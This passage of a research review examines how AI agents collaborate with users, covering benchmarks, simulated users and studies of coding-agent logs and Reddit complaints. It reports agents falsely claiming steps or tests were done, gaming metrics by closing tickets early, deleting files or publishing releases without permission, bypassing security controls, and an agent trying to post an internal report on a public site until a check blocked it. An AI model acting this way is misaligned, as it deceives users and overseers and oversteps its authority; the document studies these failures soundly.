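In the house-price experiments, the AI gave one estimate and could not ask about anything it had not seen. A longer exchange could lead to an answer that neither partner had at first. Hemmer and colleagues describe a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that detects none. Once they combine the patient's history with the suspicious regions of the scan, they may conclude that the tumour is benign. On three of the 15 houses, the pairs' estimates were on average more accurate than either partner's separate estimate. But this can happen without any exchange of knowledge, because a compromise between an estimate that is too high and one that is too low may be closer to the truth than either.

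Jain and Khurana describe how joint work could continue over weeks. In their example, a student draws correct diagrams of forces but explains them wrongly. The agent notices this and asks the teacher whether the problem might be vocabulary, and they test the idea together. The teacher then plans to clarify the words instead of repeating the diagrams, and the agent remembers this when a similar case comes up. An experiment that scored only the agent's first suggestion would leave out most of the agent's value.

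Jain and Khurana suggest measuring such work by recording how much time and effort people spend checking the agent, and by testing whether each partner can predict how the other would respond to a new situation. Tong's review warns that people may gradually lose skills they leave to an AI. Longer studies could also detect this harm, which a half-hour experiment with 15 houses is too short to show.

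## Benchmarks in which a language-model agent must find out what the user wants

Unlike the AI in the house-price experiments, an agent built on a language model can ask its partner for information it lacks. Several recent benchmarks test whether agents ask when they should and whether they use the answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing agents. In these benchmarks, only the user has some of the information the agent needs. The user is generally a second language model that plays a customer or traveller from written instructions.

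### What the agent has to draw out

In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from 2024, the agent has a company's database, tools for changing it and the company's rules, but only the user knows the request. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks, such as changing or returning an order, and 50 airline tasks (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026). The agent succeeds only if it leaves the database in the one correct state and its messages contain all the information that the user's instructions ask for.

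The agent in *UserBench* (2025) starts with the basic facts of a trip and whether the user needs a flight, a hotel or something else, but it knows none of the user's preferences. When the agent asks about the right aspect of the trip, the user reveals a preference indirectly. For example, someone who wants a direct flight might say that their last trip involved too much running between gates. If the conversation makes no progress for a fixed number of turns, the user volunteers a preference at random.

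UserGym, a suite of eight environments, includes a similar travel task. *InfoPO* (2026), which presents a method for training agents that serve users, limits each UserGym conversation to 16 turns. The score in the travel task is the success rate of the final decision, so an agent that needs ten questions does as well as one that needs two. The formal models of asking, by contrast, penalized the agent for every question.

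### A support call with tools on both sides

In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the user tools as well, an arrangement called dual control. In its telecom tasks, the agent can read and change a phone company's customer records, and the simulated user operates a simulated phone with 30 functions, half for checking the phone's state and half for changing it.

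Suppose a customer's phone is in airplane mode and roaming is off in the company's records. A program creates both faults before the conversation starts, and the call then goes as follows:

1. The user reports that mobile data isn't working.
2. The agent looks up the account, finds that roaming is off and turns it on. The user still has no data.
3. The agent can't see the phone, so it asks the user to check the status bar. The user does so and reports that airplane mode is on.
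4. The agent asks the user to turn airplane mode off, and the user does.
5. After the call, a program checks whether mobile data works. The agent scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

Neither partner could have restored the connection alone. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 tasks by combining faults in this way and used 114 of them for testing. They also gave some of the simulated users a description of a person with little technical knowledge.

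In June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49 percent of the telecom tasks, o4-mini 42 percent and GPT-4.1 34 percent. Removing the user and giving the agent all the tools raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points, so much of the difficulty came from guiding the user through the repair.

Those scores are now out of date. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page, which collects results from 30 models, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3 percent and GPT-5.4 at 98.9 percent. On a set of 114 tasks, 99.3 percent means less than one failure per run on average, so having to guide the user can lower the score by at most about one point.

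The test is easier than a real support call. The simulated user acts only when the agent asks and doesn't have to work out a solution. Asking for unnecessary checks also doesn't lower the telecom score, which depends only on the final state of the phone and the records.

### Joint work in Collaborative Gym

A travel plan or a piece of writing has no single correct final state, so people's opinions matter more. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) covers three such tasks: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper and analysing tables of data. The human and the agent can both edit a shared document and send messages at any time. In the simulated version, GPT-4o plays the user and receives information hidden from the agent, such as a budget limit or the subheadings the section should have.

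Shao and colleagues compared agents that could talk to this user with fully autonomous ones that worked from the initial request alone. The table shows travel-planning results for two of the four models they tested. The collaborative agents in the table decide at each step whether to act, send a message or wait. The last column is recalculated with unfinished plans scored as zero.

| Agent | Plans finished | Score of finished plans | Score with unfinished plans as 0 |
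|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, autonomous | 87.3% | 0.591 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, collaborative | 73.5% | 0.667 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, autonomous | 99.0% | 0.577 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, collaborative | 94.1% | 0.682 | 0.64 |

Collaboration made the finished plans better, but fewer pairs finished within the limit of 30 steps. For GPT-4o, the drop in completion outweighed the gain in quality. In data analysis, the recalculated score was lower with collaboration for all four models, though only slightly for Llama 3.1.

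The results with real people look better. Ninety-nine people took part in 150 sessions with a collaborative GPT-4o agent, 50 for each task, and every session produced a result. Participants preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's in 86 percent of travel sessions, 74 percent of data-analysis sessions and 66 percent of writing sessions. But they had contributed to the joint results, which may have made them judge those results more favourably. Nobody did the tasks without an agent, so it is also unclear whether the pairs did better than the people would have alone.

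Three of the researchers then classified the agents' failures in these 150 sessions and in 150 simulated ones. A session could contain several kinds of failure.

| Failure | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 65% | 80% |
| Situational awareness | 40% | 47% |
| Planning | 39% | 43% |
| Awareness of what its tools can do | 28% | 13% |
| Adapting to the user | 16% | 11% |

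Most of the communication failures were simple. With real users, agents failed to report progress or completion in 33 percent of sessions and failed to confirm an action before taking it in 29 percent. Failures of situational awareness included taking a critical step without permission (18 percent) and repeating a question because the agent had ignored an earlier exchange (13 percent).

Agents can also ask too many questions. In one session on birth rates during the COVID-19 pandemic, the agent asked which variables mattered, and the user named demographic factors and a time frame. The agent then asked which demographic factors. The user listed age, income and urban or rural location, and the agent asked about the time frame. Later it asked how to handle invalid entries and which birth outcomes to study. Some of these questions were useful, but the agent could have combined several of them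 in one message.

### Losing track of what has been settled

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tests whether an agent remembers the answers to its questions, using a puzzle that psychologists had used with pairs of people. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces. A Worker has 24 pieces, many of them alike, and has to recreate the pattern from the Helper's messages. Forty people, half of them as Helper and half as Worker, each solved a practice puzzle and four others with GPT-4.1. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received pictures of the Worker's progress.

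Pairs exactly recreated significantly more patterns when the Helper could see the Worker's progress (p < 0.001). Accuracy didn't improve over the four puzzles in either condition, although the puzzles reused the same pieces. In earlier studies, pairs of people who lost the shared view talked more to make up for it. Without the view, pairs that included GPT-4.1 didn't talk more, and they asked for and offered fewer corrections than pairs that had the view.

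The messages suggest why. One person in the Worker's role placed a piece and asked whether it was right. GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went on to the next piece instead of asking for a description of the board. In another pair, the person told GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece, then had to repeat the correction when the same piece came up in the next puzzle.

People adapted more than GPT-4.1 did. They started to use the piece numbers that GPT-4.1 introduced, while it kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" where a person would soon write "the checkerboard". Poelitz and colleagues stress that other models or prompts may lead to different behaviour. The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and its comparison with human pairs relies on older studies, many of which used speech instead of text.

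Two agents can lose common ground in the same way. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents the same six-by-six maze with different cells hidden from each. Together the agents could see the whole maze, and they had to agree on every move. Most of the 32 models could at least partly solve such mazes alone, but nearly all did significantly worse when paired with a copy of themselves.

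In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave coordinates as (row, column) and the second read them as (column, row). Neither had stated which order it was using. The misunderstanding wasn't immediately apparent because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order.

The problem persists in some newer models. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85 percent of the mazes when it saw the whole map. When two copies each saw part of the map and passed on their full responses, they solved almost none. This is a small model, so the result doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do. Shi and colleagues counted only complete solutions, whereas Davidson and colleagues gave partial credit.

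### Stating assumptions and choosing when to speak

A clear first message can prevent much of this confusion. In Davidson and colleagues' study, OpenAI's o3 used its first message to describe its map, a coordinate system and the starting position, and to ask for the missing cells. GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the symbols meant. The researchers scored each pair by the fraction of the distance to the goal that its agreed route covered, so a complete solution scored 1. Pairs of these two models scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 spoke second, it tended to imitate its partner's looser style.

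The researchers then let o3 write only the first message before a copy of the weaker model took over. This substantially improved the result, although o3 had seen only its own half of the maze. Bringing o3 in after two weaker models had talked for several turns helped less. The remedy requires one longer message and perhaps no extra questions. The researchers did not test it with a human partner, who normally speaks first.

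Longer messages don't always help, as GPT-5.4-nano's results with full responses show. The agents did better when they exchanged only probabilities for the next move, with Shi and colleagues' trained correction applied. After four rounds, the correction at least doubled the success rate compared with uncorrected probabilities. Part of the gain came from the design of the mazes, where the correct move was down or right 97 percent of the time. A simple rule that replaced predictions of "up" and "left" worked about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5.

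An agent can also first decide whether to speak and then choose what to do, as the collaborative agents in the travel-planning table do. With this extra step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished 94.1 percent of its travel plans, up from 67.7 percent when it chose its next action directly, and the plans' average score rose from 0.653 to 0.682. GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.641 to 0.667, but it finished slightly fewer plans.

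With the extra step, the user and the agent also shared the initiative more evenly. Shao and colleagues measure this on a scale from 0, where only one of them directs the work, to 1, where both do so equally. With GPT-4o, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.90 in travel planning. The score depends on the balance, so it doesn't show how many more questions the user had to answer.

Questions from an agent may be less of a burden if people can interrupt. Shao and colleagues compared the usual version of Collaborative Gym with one in which the human and the agent had to take turns. Twenty professionals tried both versions for travel planning and 20 for data analysis. In each task, 70 percent preferred to work without turns. However, everyone used the turn-taking version first, so some of the preference may reflect practice with the agent.

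### Training agents to ask

Prompts and extra planning steps leave the model unchanged, whereas training changes it and can reward it for the result of a whole conversation instead of for each reply. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to want either of two flights. An agent that picks one immediately is right half the time, while an agent that asks first is always right but offers no flight in its first reply. Someone who rated only first replies might prefer the guess, but a reward for the final booking favours asking.

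The agent has no reason to stop asking questions before the turn limit unless the reward also penalizes each question. A higher success rate after such training could therefore come from better questions or just from more of them, and a benchmark that scores only the final decision doesn't show which.

*MUA-RL* (2025) trains agents by reinforcement learning with a language model simulating the user, and tests them on benchmarks including τ-bench and τ²-bench. *InfoPO* uses UserGym, τ²-bench and ColBench. An agent trained and tested with simulated users may partly learn their habits, in which case better scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that people would find the agent easier to work with. However, Poelitz and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which adapting a model to do more to establish common ground improved collaboration with people.

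### Simulated and real users

A simulated user can break its rules, for example by mentioning a budget that the agent was supposed to ask about or by refusing an offer it should accept. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated user's error rate in τ-bench's retail tasks was 40 percent, and its critical error rate was 12 percent. In their telecom tasks, where the phone's functions limit what the user can do, the rates were 16 and 6 percent. An agent's score of over 99 percent would be hard to explain if critical errors were still that common, so later tests may have used a better simulator, or agents may recover from some of these errors.

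*UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent. In nearly a quarter of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, the simulated user broke its instructions, and the most common kind of breach hardly affected the agent's score. An agent trained on such conversations could receive a full reward for a task in which the simulated user gave away the answer.

A simulated user that follows every instruction may still behave unlike a person. Shao and colleagues asked annotators to compare 50 pairs of sessions, each with one real and one simulated user. In 26 percent of the judgements, annotators couldn't tell the two apart. In the rest, they identified the simulated user correctly 56.9 percent of the time, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.09). However, that result rests on only about 110 guesses, too few to rule out a modest difference. Even a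 simulated user that seems human to an observer may not affect the agent's success as a person would.

In Collaborative Gym, real users working with a GPT-4o agent always obtained a result, while a simulated user working with the same kind of agent finished only 73.5 percent of travel plans. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to people's determination to finish. The simulation's 30-step limit may also have contributed, because the real sessions averaged 42 actions.

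A more direct test is to replace the simulated user with a person and keep the agent, tasks and scoring the same. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) does this on τ-bench and asks both kinds of user to rate the agent afterwards. *Lost in Simulation*, which also uses τ-bench, concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for people. According to *UserProxyBench*, this research shows that simulated users differ from real ones and that the choice of simulator can change an agent's measured performance. It adds that models built to play users are more humanlike than ordinary assistants told to do so.

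Absolute success rates therefore predict poorly how an agent will do with people, and small differences between agents may depend on the simulator. The broad pattern of failures is more consistent between simulated and real users. When Shao and colleagues compared how common each type of failure was with the two kinds of user, the rankings were similar (a correlation of 0.80), and communication failures were the largest category in both.

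The main exceptions concern vague or unrealistic requests. Agents failed to ask for clarification in 11 percent of sessions with real users and 5 percent with simulated ones, missed implicit cues in 12 percent compared with 5, and failed to check whether a request was feasible in 13 percent compared with 3. A simulated user works from a written list of requirements, so it may state them more clearly than a person who is still deciding what they want. If so, these benchmarks underestimate how often an agent will fail to ask a real user what they mean.

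## Observation of agents in daily use

To learn what goes wrong when people give their own work to agents, researchers collect complaints, analyse records of working sessions and occasionally run experiments on real jobs.

### What people complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. They looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user had not expected. They included false claims to have finished a step, but not failures to solve a coding problem.

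The researchers first sorted 120 posts about such failures into categories. A language model then searched larger samples for failures that fitted none of them, which led to six more categories, for a total of 23. Finally, a language model applied the scheme to every post and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. On average, 95 percent of its labels matched human labels, but it missed about a third of the failures that humans had labelled.

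The table shows the seven groups of categories. Mittal and colleagues did not classify failures by what differed between the partners, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Group | Share of failures | Example | Likely mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress | World model: it expects the next attempt to work |
| Adherence | 26.8% | It departs from a plan the user approved | Constraints |
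| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports an action it never took | Inputs: the user sees the report but not the work |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | It deletes files without asking | Constraints |
| Social norms | 6.8% | It sounds more certain than it should | Mental model: the user overestimates its reliability |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names and bookings | Constraints |
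| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It marks support tickets as resolved before customers confirm | Goal: it pursues the measure instead of what the user wanted |

On this reading, 45 percent of the failures involve constraints, but a group can contain several mismatches. An agent that runs for hours may also be breaking a limit on time or money that its user never mentioned. In one post, an agent with a connection to Gmail said it couldn't send email, so it was wrong about its own abilities.

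These shares are based on complaints, and people tend to post about what annoys or alarms them. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 frequent users of agents. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories and said whether they had experienced something similar, so each category had only 14 to 17 answers. Of the 17 people asked about agents giving in to a user's opinion against the evidence, 15 had experienced it, although it made up only 1.4 percent of the failures on Reddit. Across all categories, how often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it (a correlation of 0.03).

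Participants' memories were also an incomplete record of failures. When the researchers asked participants to describe a failure before showing them any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 gave a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. The scenarios helped participants remember failures, but they could not reveal failures that participants had never noticed. Participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, so the number who had an agent bypass a security control may be higher than the five of 17 who reported it.

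After a failure, people most often changed their instructions to the agent. If it had overstepped its authority, they tended to restrict its permissions, and if it had given a false report, they tended to check its work themselves. One participant discarded an agent's changes, redid the fix by hand and from then on read every change before saving it. This participant rated the failure as only slightly serious, so severity ratings can leave out much of the work a failure causes.

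Better instructions may not help for long. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, point out that a goal or plan can stay in a shared file after its significance for the work has changed. An agent can still read it, but needs to know whether it applies. They also cite a study in which giving agents files with background on their task made the agents more expensive to run without generally improving their success.

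### Corrections in coding sessions

Session logs also contain mistakes too ordinary for people to post about. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects on GitHub. They counted an episode of misalignment when a developer's messages showed that the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant. A language model identified 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass discarded nearly half because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed a sample of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

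In the most common form, found in 38 percent of episodes, the agent violated an explicit constraint. For example, a developer asked for a minimal change that would allow one database column to be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. In 27 percent, the agent misread what the developer wanted. One developer asked for a list to be split into pages, meaning that she wanted to move from page to page, but the agent made the list scroll endlessly. In 44 percent of such misreadings, the developer had left something important unspecified, like the traveller who didn't mention her employer's limit.

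In 23 percent of episodes, the agent misreported the state of its own work, for instance by saying that a test had passed when it hadn't. It wrote faulty code in 18 percent. In 12 percent, it misdiagnosed a technical problem, often because it acted on the first plausible explanation. Such a misdiagnosis is a mismatch of world models, or of inputs if the agent hadn't yet looked at the relevant files. An episode could fall into more than one of these categories.

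In 90.5 percent of episodes, the agent only wasted effort or weakened trust, without damaging the software. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly because the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority. In one, it published a release without the required confirmation. In episodes where the log showed that the problem was resolved, the agent usually acted only after the developer objected, and it corrected itself in 3 percent of cases. But Tang and colleagues counted only episodes in which the developer objected or corrected the agent, so their data can't show how often agents catch mistakes before anyone complains.

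The two studies found opposite trends, but these may not conflict because they are based on shares of different totals. On Reddit, the share of failures that involved instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 percent over 18 months. Mittal and colleagues excluded coding errors from that total and found more complaints about wasted resources. In the coding sessions, the share that involved explicit constraints rose. Tang and colleagues included coding errors, which became a smaller part of the total. Either share could therefore change even if agents broke instructions as often as before.

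Episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Better agents could explain the drop, but so could the greater number of command-line sessions in the later data. Developers hand over larger tasks on the command line, where there were 0.05 episodes per message, compared with 0.13 in code editors. A larger share of command-line episodes involved constraints (49 percent, compared with 32 percent in code editors), and when command-line agents did damage, it more often extended beyond the code. The two settings also involve different agents and tasks, so the differences between them may not come from how developers delegate.

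Users can correct an agent often even when the collaboration is going well. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Developers corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns. Yet a language model rated 87.5 percent of the sessions at 50 or more on a 100-point scale of success, and human ratings of a smaller sample were similar. The most common type of user kept a stable goal and corrected many details.

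About 59 percent of the code the agents wrote ended up in the version developers saved to the project. Developers discarded most of the rest. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the saved code, the figure was 65 percent, but Baumann and colleagues caution that those developers may have checked less carefully. They also report that results differed in an earlier release of the dataset, from which Tang and colleagues quote 44 percent. Such figures can therefore become outdated within months.

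Both studies cover people who chose to make their sessions public, which excludes most company work. They are also not independent, because Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from *SWE-chat*. If a developer used the editor to fix a bug without mentioning it, the conversation contains no pushback.

### How much freedom users grant

Developers can also prevent a mistake by reviewing each action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long required this review by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

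The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. But experienced users may give it harder tasks, which need more correction. People who complete 750 sessions within a few months also probably differ from those who give up early, so part of the trend may not come from individuals changing how they work.

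Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied technical context or corrected the agent in 32 percent, and interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. In another 7 percent, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely ask for clarification. The two findings are compatible because people rarely interrupt agents either. Anthropic warns that its agent may not stop at the right moments, a problem that also appeared in the benchmarks.

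By mid-2026, users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39 percent of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic suspects that many people approve requests out of habit. A careful user might also approve nearly all of them, since most are probably harmless. A plan is easier than a single command to compare with one's own goal, so asking users to approve plans may reveal more mismatches.

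Anthropic published these later figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Outsiders can't inspect the sessions, and in the earlier study Anthropic's own model classified the reasons for interruptions. The results also cover only one company's products and mostly concern programming, where people can check an agent's work more easily than they can check legal or medical advice.

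### Expected, felt and measured speed

Researchers cannot tell from these logs how the same work would have gone without an agent. For that they need a comparison group, like the one in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), an experiment by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In the experiment, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks in advance, such as fixing a bug, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. When it was, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

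The table converts the results into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 19 percent slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. It is clearer that the developers misjudged the effect, because even the lower end contradicts the speedup they thought they had experienced. Months of work had hardly changed their beliefs, probably because they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. In Marvin's game, by contrast, players learned after every object whether they had been right to accept his answer.

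The mistaken belief probably contributed to the slowdown. Developers were free to work without AI even when the rules allowed it, and someone who cared only about speed and knew that AI would slow them down would not have used it. But the study doesn't show that the developers were wrong to use it by their own standards, since they may have accepted a longer task in return for less effort.

These results are for the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. For the ten who had also taken part in the first study, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new participants, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so both intervals include zero.

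METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. For example, suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the others. AI then saves her 25 percent of her time, but if she submits only the tasks where it makes no difference, the experiment will measure no saving.

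Lower pay than in the first study may also have discouraged people from taking part. Those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that it saves them time, because people in the first study were confident that it did when it didn't.

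Other methods give much higher figures. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff would have taken without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time the staff actually spent suggested that AI made them 1.5 to 13 times faster on those tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that used a version of this method on OpenAI's Codex project, warns that the method overstates productivity gains. If someone spends an hour with an agent building a tool that would have taken ten hours to build alone, this counts as a tenfold speedup, even if they would never have built the tool without the agent.

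In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first study had been. The value of work can rise without the work getting faster, so the estimate for March 2025 doesn't contradict the slowdown measured around that time. But nobody has checked these estimates against a comparison group either.

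### A blocked upload

A single incident can show how hard it is to identify a mismatch from a log. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude Code tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, although internal material was not supposed to leave the company. An automatic check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to choose what to do next. Anthropic has since described new rules for such checks, which cover where an agent may send confidential information and require them to determine whether a destination is public. It doesn't say that this incident led to the rules.

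The agent may not have known that the report had to stay inside the company. It may have known the rule but misread it, for example by taking a request to share the report as permission to use any site. Or it may have understood the rule and still given more weight to finishing the task. It may also have wrongly believed that only colleagues could open the page.

If each explanation makes the attempt equally likely, seeing the attempt doesn't favour any of them. The agent's own account may not help much, since agents also misreport simpler things, such as whether a test passed. Researchers would have to repeat the task and the failed upload with the rule stated, as in the test with the traveller's fare limit. If the agent still tried to publish the report, ignorance of the rule could not be the explanation.

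Even if the agent stopped, it might have had another aim that an instruction could override, as in the experiments with sponsored flights. The researchers could therefore also tell the agent that the report was confidential and the site was public, without forbidding anything. An agent that had been wrong about those facts would probably stop, while one that prioritized finishing the task might continue.

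Causes are also hard to determine from larger collections of logs. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause for 27 percent of their episodes. The most common cause they assigned, at 36 percent, was that the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received. The agent may have misunderstood the instruction or given more weight to something else. Two researchers who independently labelled the causes of 100 episodes agreed on only 65 percent of them.

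Some causes are easier to recognise. In about 4 percent of episodes, the agent lost track of something settled earlier, such as a design the developer had chosen. In about 2 percent, it followed its usual habits instead of an explicit request, for example by adding extra checks to a script the developer wanted kept minimal. Tang and colleagues suggest recording the state of the project along with the conversation. This would help show what information was available to the agent when it acted, though not how it weighed that information against finishing the task.
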